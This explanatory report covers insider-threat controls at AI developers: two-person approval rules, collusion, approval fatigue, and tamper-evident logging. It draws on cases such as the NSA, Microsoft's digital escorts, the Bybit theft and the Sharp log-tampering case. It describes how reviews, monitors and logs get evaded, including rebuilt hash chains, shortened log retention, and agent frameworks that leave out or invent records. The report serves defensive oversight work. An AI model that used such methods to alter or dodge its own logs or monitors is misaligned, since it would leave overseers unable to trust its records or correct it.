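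### Ways to involve a second person

Most often, the second person's role is to review a request. For example, an engineer asks to move model weights to a new server, and a colleague reads the reason and approves or refuses the request. This takes a few minutes, but the colleague sees only a description of the work, and the engineer may do something different once they have access.

In a change review, which suits code and system prompts, the second person judges the exact change instead of a description of it.

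Two people can also work together, in the same room or on a shared screen, until the job ends. The second person can notice a departure from the plan as it happens, but has to spend as many hours on the job as the engineer.

A company can also split a cryptographic key so that several holders must combine their parts to use it. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and the company draws the line y = 7 + 3x. Three holders get one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One holder alone can't find the secret, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single part reveals nothing. Using a curve instead of a line raises the number of holders needed to three or more.

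Splitting a key among several people suits keys that are rarely used, such as the one that signs a list of approved releases. If any three of five holders can use the key, the company can lose two holders and still sign, while a thief needs three parts. But when the holders combine their parts on one computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the whole key. Some systems avoid this by giving each person a separate key and requiring several signatures.

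### Which actions justify the delay

A second person is worth the trouble when an action is hard to undo, affects every user or weakens another safeguard. For a deployed AI system, a reasonable starting list might be:

| Action | Suitable form of the rule |
|---|---|
| Reading or copying weights | Approval of each request; side-by-side work for large transfers |
| Raising an egress limit | Approval by somebody outside the network team |
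| Editing the live system prompt or classifier settings | Review of the exact change |
| Signing a release | Split key or several signatures |
| Deleting a live database or its backups | Approval, then a waiting period before the deletion takes effect |
| Restarting a server or reading error codes | None |

The forms differ greatly in how much staff time they take. Approving the 1,920 three-hour grants in the earlier example took 160 hours a year. Side-by-side work on every grant would take 5,760 extra hours a year, about the workload of three full-time employees. If only 5% of the grants involve the weights, side-by-side work on those 96 would take 288 hours.

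The engineer also has to wait for an answer. If approvers take 15 minutes to respond, the 1,920 requests add 480 hours of waiting, some of it during faults that customers can see. Having an approver awake at all hours takes about five full-time people, unless the company can use staff in other time zones or people already on duty.

Software has to enforce the two-person rule. By May 2025, xAI required a review before anyone changed Grok's system prompt, but someone still bypassed the review.

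### What Anthropic and OpenAI describe

In its 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that any employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The company also requires extra reviews of some changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, and it assigns the most critical parts to named teams. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

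Anthropic presents two-party control mainly as a defence against someone compromising a single account. By February 2026, it also required a second employee to approve access to other sensitive resources, which the public version of its report does not name. Its protections still did not cover insiders who can request access to the weights, so Anthropic doesn't seem to rely on the second employee to stop a dishonest colleague.

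Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes similar measures at OpenAI, which requires several people to approve infrastructure changes and grants of access to unreleased weights. Approving a grant may be weaker than approving each use, because if the grant lasts a month, the engineer can return to the weights many times on one approval. Neither company's description includes how often approvers refuse requests, which would help an outsider judge whether approvers read the requests.

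### The NSA's rule after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). He had worked as a system administrator, which gave him access to the data on the computers he ran. Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors, had that level of access in certain sections, as The Washington Times (2013) reported.

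According to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*, Alexander was considering a rule requiring two people "with comparable levels of authority and experience" to be present before anyone reached highly sensitive data, even for maintenance. Soon afterwards he announced that the NSA had adopted a two-person rule for administrators and locked its server rooms so that only teams of two could enter. A news report quoted by Schneier in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* said the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, so the rule would take time to spread.

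Three years later the rule was still only partly in place. An August 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General estimated that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents. It examined seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had begun in response, and found that the agency had effectively implemented two and partly implemented two more, one of which was two-person access to data centres. Auditors found unlocked server racks inside the protected rooms at three of the four sites they visited. Even if two people enter such a room together, one can open an unlocked rack while the other is busy elsewhere.

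The NSA also failed to reduce the number of people with privileged access. It could not show how many it had started with, because staff no longer had the spreadsheet containing the count. It removed this access from some users and made them reapply, but the total then kept rising. The agency had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. Much of the published audit is blacked out, so the public can't tell how often staff worked alone where the rule called for two people.

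### How much another reviewer adds

Under an ordinary two-person rule, one of the two people is the requester, so only one person reviews the request. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of bad requests. The two-person rule then lets 40% through. Adding a second reviewer who judges independently lowers this to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, because a bad request passes only if both reviewers miss the problem. The process then requires three people, including the requester.

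The improvement also shrinks quickly under more realistic assumptions:

| Who reviews the request | Bad requests that pass |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% |
| Two independent reviewers | 16% |
| Two independent reviewers, when half the bad requests are easy to spot (90% caught) and half are hard (30% caught) | 25% |
| Two reviewers who each catch only 45% because they rely on each other | 30% |
| Two reviewers who rely on the same false description | 40% |
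| Two reviewers, one of them an accomplice | 40% |
| One reviewer, who is an accomplice | 100% |

When both reviewers rely on the same false description, whatever convinces one also convinces the other, so the second reviewer adds no protection. Even then, the 40% figure is optimistic, because it depends on the description sometimes looking wrong. If it never does, every bad request passes.

A second reviewer can also add no benefit if the two rely on each other. If each person's catch rate falls from 60% alone to about 37% with a partner, the pair misses as much as one person working alone.

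Somebody should also follow up an engineer's first refused request before the engineer can submit another. If an engineer can keep submitting bad requests and each has a 16% chance of being approved, at least one of five will be approved about 58% of the time.

Getting close to 16% requires each reviewer to be independent of the requester and the other reviewer, to understand the action, to see what will really happen, and to be able to refuse. Real systems have failed on each of these points.

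### Independence and collusion

A two-person rule would have been useless if the two people were Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, the twins whom Opexus dismissed in 2025. When Muneeb wanted a complainant's password, Sohaib looked it up for him. Close friends and people who share a grievance pose a similar problem, though a company is less likely to know about the connection.

Letting engineers choose their own approvers makes collusion easy. Suppose two of forty engineers are working together, and honest approvers miss 40% of bad requests. If the requester can pick the approver, the pair's request always passes. If software picks one of the other 39 engineers at random, the accomplice gets the request about 2.6% of the time. The overall chance of approval then falls to about 42%, barely more than the 40% a dishonest engineer would have alone.

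The pair could still cancel and resubmit the request until the software picks the accomplice. They would need 27 tries for a better than even chance of success. Sending a resubmitted request back to the original approver prevents this.

Random assignment doesn't help if one person controls both accounts. An administrator who can reset a colleague's password, or register a new security key in the colleague's name, can approve their own request. The people who manage accounts therefore need a second approver from outside their team.

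### Microsoft's digital escorts

For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft met this requirement by having Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, carry out the engineers' instructions. ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025.

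An engineer without clearance opened a support ticket, met an escort on a video call and sent over the commands, which the escort pasted into the government system. Every job involved two people, and the engineer never touched the system directly, but the escorts often couldn't tell what the commands would do. A Microsoft contractor advertised escort jobs from $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills preferred.

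Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that escorts "would have no idea" if a script labeled as a repair did something malicious. He thought the arrangement provided a recording and a witness. An escort still in the job was sure that somebody would eventually catch a malicious update, but didn't know whether they would catch it before it did damage.

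Microsoft replied that it trained its escorts and had other layers of protection, including an internal review of requests and automated checks of code. Those layers may have worked well, and ProPublica did not report a confirmed attack through the arrangement. But if an escort can't understand the commands, the other layers have to provide nearly all the protection against a well-disguised malicious one.

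The weakness was foreseeable, because US government guidance on maintenance at restricted sites already called for escorts who were technically qualified as well as cleared. Microsoft's version of escorting worked over the internet and used escorts who were cleared but often not technically qualified.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department systems in July 2025. The following month, the Pentagon sent the company a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and opened an investigation into the engineers' work, according to ProPublica. The Pentagon then changed its rules for cloud suppliers. ProPublica reported that only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on the department's cloud systems, and that escorts must be technically qualified in whatever they give access to. Suppliers must also keep detailed maintenance records.

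The qualification rule is more useful for an AI developer, because a dishonest engineer can come from anywhere. Ideally, the person who approves a change to an inference server would have the skills to make it themselves. But perhaps only six people in the company understand the software that loads the weights, and they probably sit together. To get an approver who is both qualified and independent, the company may have to train somebody on another team.

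### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required at least three people to sign any transfer from the wallet that held its reserves. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, and the exchange lost more than $1.4 billion. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the signers had approved an instruction that gave attackers control of the wallet.

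The attackers, a North Korean state group, had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the web page where the signers reviewed transfers. They then changed the page to show false details to Bybit while working normally for everyone else, so they did not need to steal the signers' keys or bribe anyone at Bybit. Although these attackers were outsiders, an insider who could edit an approval page would have the same opportunity.

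If three signers each independently caught 60% of bad transfers, only 6.4% would get through. At Bybit the signers all trusted the same web page, so the extra signatures added very little. Pfeiffer (2020), writing about hospital medication, defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources, so three people reading one page would not count as a check.

The signers may have had a second way to check the instruction, since many people approve transfers on a separate hardware device that can display what they are about to sign. However, Rivas and colleagues found that the true and false instructions looked similar on such devices and were very hard to read. Bybit had also approved a legitimate transfer of the same unusual type a month earlier. A careful signer might have noticed the difference, but it seems unfair to make the safety of $1.4 billion depend on that.

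Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends checking each transfer with a second program on a separate, secure computer, and comparing the result with what the signing device shows. Rivas and colleagues also suggest a service that automatically checks transfers against fixed policies. Such a service isn't affected by fatigue, and it could have rejected an instruction to change who controls the wallet, whatever the web page showed.

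People approving access to an AI system can easily make the same mistake. Suppose an engineer asks to copy the weights to the company's own servers in Frankfurt, but the command sends them somewhere else. If the approval page only repeats the engineer's description, the approver can't see the real destination. The page should show the destination and file names taken from the command that will run, and the approval should become invalid if anyone changes that command afterwards.

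Anthropic uses an automated version of this comparison for code. A Claude model reviews proposed changes and looks for mismatches between the stated purpose and the actual effect, mainly in infrastructure code. The model's review gives the human reviewer a second source of information, though a skilled insider might write a change that deceives both the model and the reviewer.

### The ability to refuse

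Microsoft's escorts were allowed to end a session, and according to Erickson, they would do so and file an incident report if they suspected malicious activity. But it is hard to stop an expert's work over a suspicion you can't explain, so this permission was probably of little use to escorts without technical knowledge.

Rank can have a similar effect on people who do understand the work. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, cites evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation. A junior engineer who has to approve a request from the head of infrastructure is in much the same position.

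It helps if the approver reports to a different manager from the requester and doesn't have to give the requester a reason for refusing. If nobody answers, the system should treat the request as refused. A company can also count refusals. If approvers have allowed 1,920 requests in a row, all of the requests may have been good, but the company has reason to check whether the approvers read them.

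None of this protects against a theft ordered by a cloud company's executives, which was Habryka's worry. If both employees answer to the person giving the order, neither can easily refuse. A developer worried about this needs the second approver to work for a different company, and has to accept delays when that company is slow to respond.

### Evidence from hospitals

Much of the data on double-checking comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a medicine before giving it. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of those doses, hospital policy required an independent double-check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect. Nurses double-checked more than 90% of these, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the rest, one nurse had already told the other some of the details.

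A reviewer who did not know which doses nurses had double-checked then found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses. Many of the errors were minor. The difference was still not significant after the researchers adjusted for the nurses, patients and wards. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check.

Where double-checks were optional, doses that got one had fewer errors than doses that didn't (29 per 100, against 37). This may mean that people check better when they see a reason to, but nurses chose which doses to double-check, so the two groups of doses may have differed in other ways.

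Since hardly any of the Sydney checks were independent, they reveal little about how well independent ones work. A randomized trial from 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested this directly. It put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through simulated medication rounds with planted errors. Each nurse worked both alone and in a pair whose members checked separately. The last column below shows what the pairs would have caught if their misses had been completely independent:

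| Nurses | Errors caught alone | Errors caught by a pair | Predicted for a fully independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Experienced nurses came close to the prediction. Early-career nurses did slightly worse with a partner than alone, although the difference was not statistically significant. The trial also found social loafing, in which people put in less effort because they share a task. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. Part of the shortfall could also come from errors that were hard to see, which both nurses would tend to miss. Independent checking added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

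The wider evidence is inconclusive. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies of very uneven quality. According to Zhao and colleagues, only three were good, and only one of those linked double-checks to fewer errors. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes a hospital that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines and followed 4,417 children over 40 months. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not rise.

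These figures apply only partly to computer security. A nurse checking a colleague's work is looking for an honest mistake that the colleague would want found, but a dishonest engineer makes a bad request look ordinary, so approvers would probably catch fewer bad requests than the nurses caught errors. The habits that weakened the nurses' checks, such as telling a colleague what to expect and relying on a partner, have little to do with medicine and are likely to appear among engineers too.

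The hospital studies also leave out two benefits. A two-person rule may deter an engineer who would otherwise be tempted, and it makes a stolen password less useful. An approver who phones the engineer to ask whether she sent the request can stop a thief without understanding the request.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve harmless requests all day tend to stop reading them. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that the required second check had become a performance to satisfy the rule. One nurse explained why a repeat check seemed pointless: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is reasonable when the only concern is honest mistakes and the prescription hasn't changed, but an insider can exploit it by making a bad request look like last week's.

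Suppose twenty approvers share the 1,920 yearly requests, and one request a year is malicious. Each approver reads 96 requests a year and receives a malicious one about once in twenty years. Most will change jobs before they see one. Telling them to stay alert probably won't help much, because in their experience every request is fine.

Cutting the number of requests that people review is more promising. If software approves routine restarts and only the 96 requests that touch the weights go to a person, each approver gets about five a year and has little reason to skim. The company can also plant a few harmless but clearly improper requests. This gives approvers something to find and is the only practical way to learn whether the real catch rate is close to 60%.

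AI can do some of the reading, but this adds risks. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that an AI supervisor checking its employees' use of Claude Code raised about 10,000 flags a week. At two minutes each, reading them all would take more than eight full-time people. To reduce this work, another model removes common false alarms and an AI tool summarizes the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic had tested only the supervisor, which caught 91% of attacks in one set of simulated cases. The model that removes false alarms was untested and could also remove a real attack.

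### Whether extra people can make security worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites can make them less secure. An added guard may be an insider threat. Guards may also put in less effort because they rely on one another, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

If one administrator in 1,000 would steal the weights, a group of 40 has about a 3.9% chance of containing at least one thief. Adding 40 approvers with the same access raises this to 7.7%. But approvers only need the power to allow or refuse requests, and a thief with only that power can't copy anything without an accomplice. Sagan's objection is therefore much stronger against companies that give every approver an administrator's login for convenience.

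The hospital trial partly supports his point about effort. Pairs still caught more errors than individuals overall, and the harm, if any, was limited to less experienced nurses. That is a reason to choose approvers carefully and to hide each person's decision from the others until all have answered.

His point about bigger risks fits the digital escorts well. The second person was supposed to reduce risk, but also allowed Microsoft to take the risk of using engineers in China on those systems, which the Pentagon's rules would otherwise have excluded.

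The usual reply is that no safeguard has to work alone. The NSA made this argument to its auditors in 2016, writing that no single measure could remove the threat and that it relied on layers. The argument is persuasive if the layers fail for different reasons. For example, a limit on outbound data still slows a thief who fooled the approver, unless the same approver can raise the limit.

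## Keeping logs that reveal alteration

Approval systems record who asked for access and who granted it, and servers record who logged in and what they changed. Investigators depend on these logs after an incident. But the people whose actions appear in a log often run the machine that stores it, so they may be able to delete or alter entries.

A tamper-evident log is a record that lets people detect later changes and deletions. An administrator can still alter it, but the alteration is much less likely to go unnoticed.

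### The Sharp case

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer and cloud administrator at a wireless equipment maker that prosecutors did not name but the press identified as Ubiquiti. In December 2020 he used his administrator's access to download gigabytes of the company's confidential data. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023), said that he also altered the company's log retention policies, which set how long records are kept. He also renamed session files to make coworkers look responsible.

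Shortening the log retention period is an easy way to destroy evidence. If somebody cuts it from 90 days to one, the system automatically deletes the older records, and the change can look like routine maintenance.

In January 2021, while on the team repairing the breach, Sharp anonymously demanded 50 bitcoin from the company, then worth about $1.9 million. He had used a private network service to hide where he was connecting from, but an internet outage at his home briefly exposed his real IP address, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021), from the same office. Purchase records showed that he had bought the service about six months before the theft. He told the FBI that someone else must have used his PayPal account.

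The investigators were partly lucky, since no company can count on a fault in the thief's home internet connection. The purchase records were more dependable evidence, because Sharp presumably could not tamper with them.

Days after the FBI searched his home, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and told the press that an unknown hacker had taken control of the company's cloud accounts. Its shares fell by about 20%, a loss of more than $4 billion. Such a story would be hard to disprove if the company's own administrator had been editing the logs. Sharp pleaded guilty in 2023 and received six years in prison.

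Tampering with logs can be as simple as deleting them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, the Akhter brothers deleted event logs along with the databases.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry covers the entry's own text and the hash of the entry before it. In this invented log, the hashes have four characters instead of the usual 64. The last column shows what an auditor would calculate after Lee, an engineer, changed entry 2 to say that he had read only error messages:

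| Entry | What the hash covers | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 02:10, Lee logs in to server 14 | Text of entry 1 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2. 02:25, Lee reads the weight files | Text of entry 2, and 3f9a | b812 | e57c |
| 3. 02:40, Lee logs out | Text of entry 3, and the hash of entry 2 | 6d04 | 91bb |

If Lee changes only the text, the auditor calculates e57c for entry 2 but finds b812 in the log. If Lee replaces b812 with e57c, entry 2 looks right, but entry 3 no longer matches. Each repair moves the mismatch to the next entry.

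The hash has to cover an entry's labels as well as its contents. A hash of the contents alone would not have changed when Sharp renamed the session files.

Unfortunately, Lee can keep replacing hashes to the end of the chain. Once he replaces 6d04 with 91bb, every hash matches again. Rebuilding a long chain is also quick. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a logger for AI agents that typically took about 48 microseconds to add an entry. At that speed, somebody could rebuild a chain of a million entries in about 48 seconds.

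Even a careless edit to the newest entry can go undetected. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. The chain alone revealed the tampering at nine positions but not at the last entry, because no later hash depended on it.

### Lodging the latest hash with a witness

Suppose the log server had sent its latest hash, 6d04, to an outside auditor at 02:45. Lee's rebuilt chain ends in 91bb, so the auditor can tell that somebody altered the log. One hash is enough because it depends on every entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for AI agents, acknowledges that only an outside copy of the hash can expose an administrator who rewrites the whole chain.

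The witness, who holds hashes of the log, has to be outside the administrator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a company keeps an append-only log (one that accepts new entries but no changes) within its own trust domain, everyone else still has to trust the company. An auditor, a customer or a commercial timestamping service could hold the hashes without learning anything about the log's contents. A 32-byte hash every minute adds up to less than 17 megabytes a year.

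Lee can still alter an entry before the next hash goes out, so sending a hash every minute gives him at most a minute to do it. The witness should also raise an alarm if a hash is late, since someone who wants more time could delay sending it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues sent their hashes to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organization controls. They estimated that covering 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They think this is worthwhile mainly when organizations in a dispute have not agreed on a witness beforehand. For an AI developer and its auditor, an ordinary agreement to store the hashes is probably simpler.

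A machine can also protect its older log entries while it is out of contact. In the late 1990s Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed giving the logging machine and a trusted machine the same initial secret key. The logging machine uses the key to mark an entry, hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old one. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an intruder who takes over at 03:00 can't recover the key from 02:25 or forge an entry from that time. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can calculate all the later ones and check every mark.

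The intruder can delete old entries, but the trusted machine will detect this at the next contact. From 03:00 onwards the intruder can also write any entries they like, and Schneier and Kelsey said that no method can prevent this. In an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey added that such logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes the entries.

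That is a serious limit against insiders, because someone who administered the machine from its first day could have copied the first key. Schneier and Kelsey themselves wrote that a machine with a fast, reliable connection should send each log entry elsewhere as it is created. Servers in a data centre normally have such a connection.

Just-in-time access makes this more useful because the system can record a login and send the entry to the outside store before it opens the connection. The engineer may then control what the server writes next, but she can't reach the record of her login.

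### Merkle trees

Checking one old entry in a hash chain is slow because the auditor also has to work through every later entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving one randomly chosen entry was in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, while their own design needed 3 kilobytes.

A log can use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two, and the two into one, called the root. Any change to an entry changes the root, so the witness can store the root instead of the last hash of a chain.

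An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the root and a copy of entry 3. The log supplies three more hashes:

| Step | The auditor starts with | The log supplies | The auditor calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of entry 3 | Hash of entry 4 | Joint hash of entries 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Joint hash of entries 3 and 4 | Joint hash of entries 1 and 2 | Joint hash of entries 1 to 4 |
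| 3 | Joint hash of entries 1 to 4 | Joint hash of entries 5 to 8 | Root |

If the result matches the root that the witness stored, entry 3 is in the log and nobody has changed it. The auditor never sees the text of the other seven entries. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of about a billion entries (2 to the power of 30) contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

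A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the log had four entries at noon and has eight by evening. The noon root is the joint hash of entries 1 to 4. The log supplies the joint hash of entries 5 to 8, and the auditor combines the two. If somebody changed entry 2 in the afternoon, the result won't match the evening root. Other log sizes can need more hashes, but a log of a billion entries needs at most 31.

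The best-known use of this design is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that anyone can search these logs for a certificate issued for their site without their knowledge. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same design to the actions of AI agents, reports that the system now covers billions of certificates.

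An insider can still show one version of the log to the auditor and another to investigators, each with valid proofs. Bindschaedler and colleagues created forked logs of this kind at ten points. Checking either version alone revealed nothing, but comparing them with the root stored outside exposed all ten forks. Witnesses therefore need to compare the roots they each receive.

Running such a log is fairly cheap. Feisty Duck, a security training company, reported that one certificate log with a newer design costs about $10,000 a year. But outside logs can close. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of certificates, would shut its older logs in February 2026 and move to the newer design. A developer that uses an outside log should keep its own copies of the roots and proofs, and have a second witness.

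### Events that never reach the log

These methods protect only the entries that a log receives. If an engineer switches off logging before reading the weights, the chain has no record of the access but still passes every check. Logging can also stop by accident, as it did when Anthropic's setting for contractors stopped the logging of suspicious requests.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao and Hoang, 2025) found that existing tamper-evident loggers lose a lot of data under heavy load, while the paper's own design lost almost none. A developer should test its logger at peak traffic, because an insider could wait for a busy hour, or create one, to keep their actions out of the log.

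Numbering log entries can reveal some of these losses. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording groups of AI agents, places recorders at points that an agent must pass through to act, such as calls to a model or a tool. Each recorder numbers its entries in order, so if entry 4,018 follows entry 4,016, entry 4,017 is missing. But numbering can't reveal an action that took a route with no recorder.

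The best remedy is probably a second record, written by a system that anyone able to alter the first doesn't control. Suppose the storage system logs no reads of the weights one night, and the access system shows no permission to read them. Both logs look normal. But if the network equipment at the edge of the site counted 1.4 terabytes going out to an unfamiliar address that night, somebody should investigate rather than assume the storage log is complete.

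Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works out what comparing an agent's log with other records can prove. In one invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. These records don't show whether the agent sent the fourth, so the claim remains undecided.

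One email that the agent definitely sent without approval disproves the firm's claim, if the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence covering every email. A record written only by the agent and its operators cannot provide this, because they could have left out an email without changing any other entry. The same problem arises when an engineer services a server and also controls its only log.

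An entry can also be false even if no one has altered it. If a thief uses Lee's password, the log records the thief's actions under Lee's name, and the hash chain preserves the mistake. Physical security keys make this less likely.

A log doesn't prevent the actions it records. An engineer who copies the weights at 02:25 still has them after the auditor confirms the entry. Crosby and Wallach wrote that nobody can detect tampering with a log that is never examined. Automated tools can do much of the examining, but they depend on the same entries.

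### Agents that write their own records

Missing entries are a worse problem with AI agents, because the software that runs an agent usually also writes the only record of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one of these programs and made the program write false records. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and the chain passed its check in all 28.

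They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool request at a time. If the model sends several at once, the software rejects them and records neither the model's reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this or a similar fault left gaps in 19 records, all of which looked complete.

Careful reading was not much help. Dai and colleagues made small changes to agents' records and asked AI models and people whether each record had been altered. They also kept a separate ledger of the messages passing between the agent software and the model, and compared it with the records. They tested the ledger on a different set of records, so the last row is only roughly comparable:

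| Who or what checked | Altered records caught | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the outside ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The ledger's advantage is probably too large for the different records to explain. An insider who controls both the agent software and the ledger could still falsify both, so different people should administer them.

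Most other work in this area is at an early stage. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of an agent's whole session with a signature and an outside timestamp, which makes later changes detectable but can't show that the record was complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their logger mainly on simulated agents and did not compare it with simpler ways of storing hashes externally. They suggest protecting the recorder with attestation so that an operator can't quietly replace it, but have not built this.

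### What to record

For a deployed AI system, the most important entries are fairly few. Each should have a second record for comparison:

| Event | What the entry should contain | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or copying weights | Person or program, files, amount of data, destination, approved request | Network traffic counts |
| Changing a system prompt, classifier or classifier setting | Hashes of the old and new versions, who proposed and approved the change | Hashes reported by the running servers |
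| Issuing agent credentials | Agent, owner, permissions, expiry time | Logins seen by the systems that accept the credentials |
| Using emergency access | Person, reason, start and end times, commands | Outage reports |
| Changing what a log records or how long it lasts | Old and new settings, who approved the change | Settings reported by the outside store |

The last row would have been the most useful one against Sharp, and might also have exposed the contractor setting at Anthropic.

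Log entries have to be specific. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for identifying AI agents requires a log to include the action an agent requested but does not require details such as an email's recipient. From a log with only the required information, an investigator could learn that the bookkeeping agent had sent a reminder, but not that it went to the wrong client.

The Pentagon now requires its cloud suppliers' maintenance logs to identify both the escort and the engineer, with their country of origin, and to list the commands they ran and the settings they changed, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation*. An AI developer could reasonably ask the same of any outside company that services its servers.

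Bindschaedler and colleagues log agents' activity in separate fields for what the agent proposed, which rules checked it, who approved it, what ran and what changed. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it can contain private information. In a simulated incident, searching the text of an ordinary log for one safety check returned 79 results, of which one was relevant. Searching the separate fields returned only the relevant one.

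Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. According to Zhao, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and from 2 August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a developer that records only what the law requires may still be unable to show who read the weights.

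### Who should hold the copies

Sharp was his company's cloud administrator, so a second copy in another account he administered would not have helped much. The people whose actions the log records should not be able to delete the copies, and ideally those who can should report to a different manager. Servers should be able to add entries to the outside store but not change or remove them.

A developer can keep the full log with its own security team and give an outside auditor only the roots. The auditor can then detect tampering without reading customers' conversations. But if an insider destroys the full log, the roots prove only that it existed. The developer therefore needs at least one more complete copy, under a separate login.

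Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for centralized logs of the company's AI development work. Centralizing the logs makes it easier to compare records from different systems. However, a few administrators could then alter the evidence about everyone, including themselves, so an outside witness is especially valuable.

Cloud providers are harder to deal with because only they can record what their operators do to the software and hardware underneath a developer's server. The developer can ask for a copy of those entries, or at least their hashes, as the events happen. Having these copies makes it harder for the provider to rewrite its log later. But if the provider's executives ordered a theft, as Habryka feared, they could probably also keep it out of the log.

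### Privacy and the cost of keeping records

A log that nobody can alter makes it hard for a company to delete a customer's data on request. The usual solution is to store a hash of each conversation in the log's chain and keep the encrypted text elsewhere. The company can then delete a conversation by destroying the key or the encrypted text. In *aiAuthZ*, the log also records the deletion, and the chain still passes its checks.

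A hash of a short text, such as a phone number, may not hide it, because anyone who has the hash can hash every possible number until one matches. The software should therefore add a random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the conversation.

Encryption can also limit what an auditor sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an investigator who needs three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. But the software derives every event's key from a single batch key. Anyone who gets the batch key can read the whole batch, and deleting one event's key doesn't make that event unreadable while the batch key exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that whether destroying keys satisfies European privacy law depends on the circumstances.

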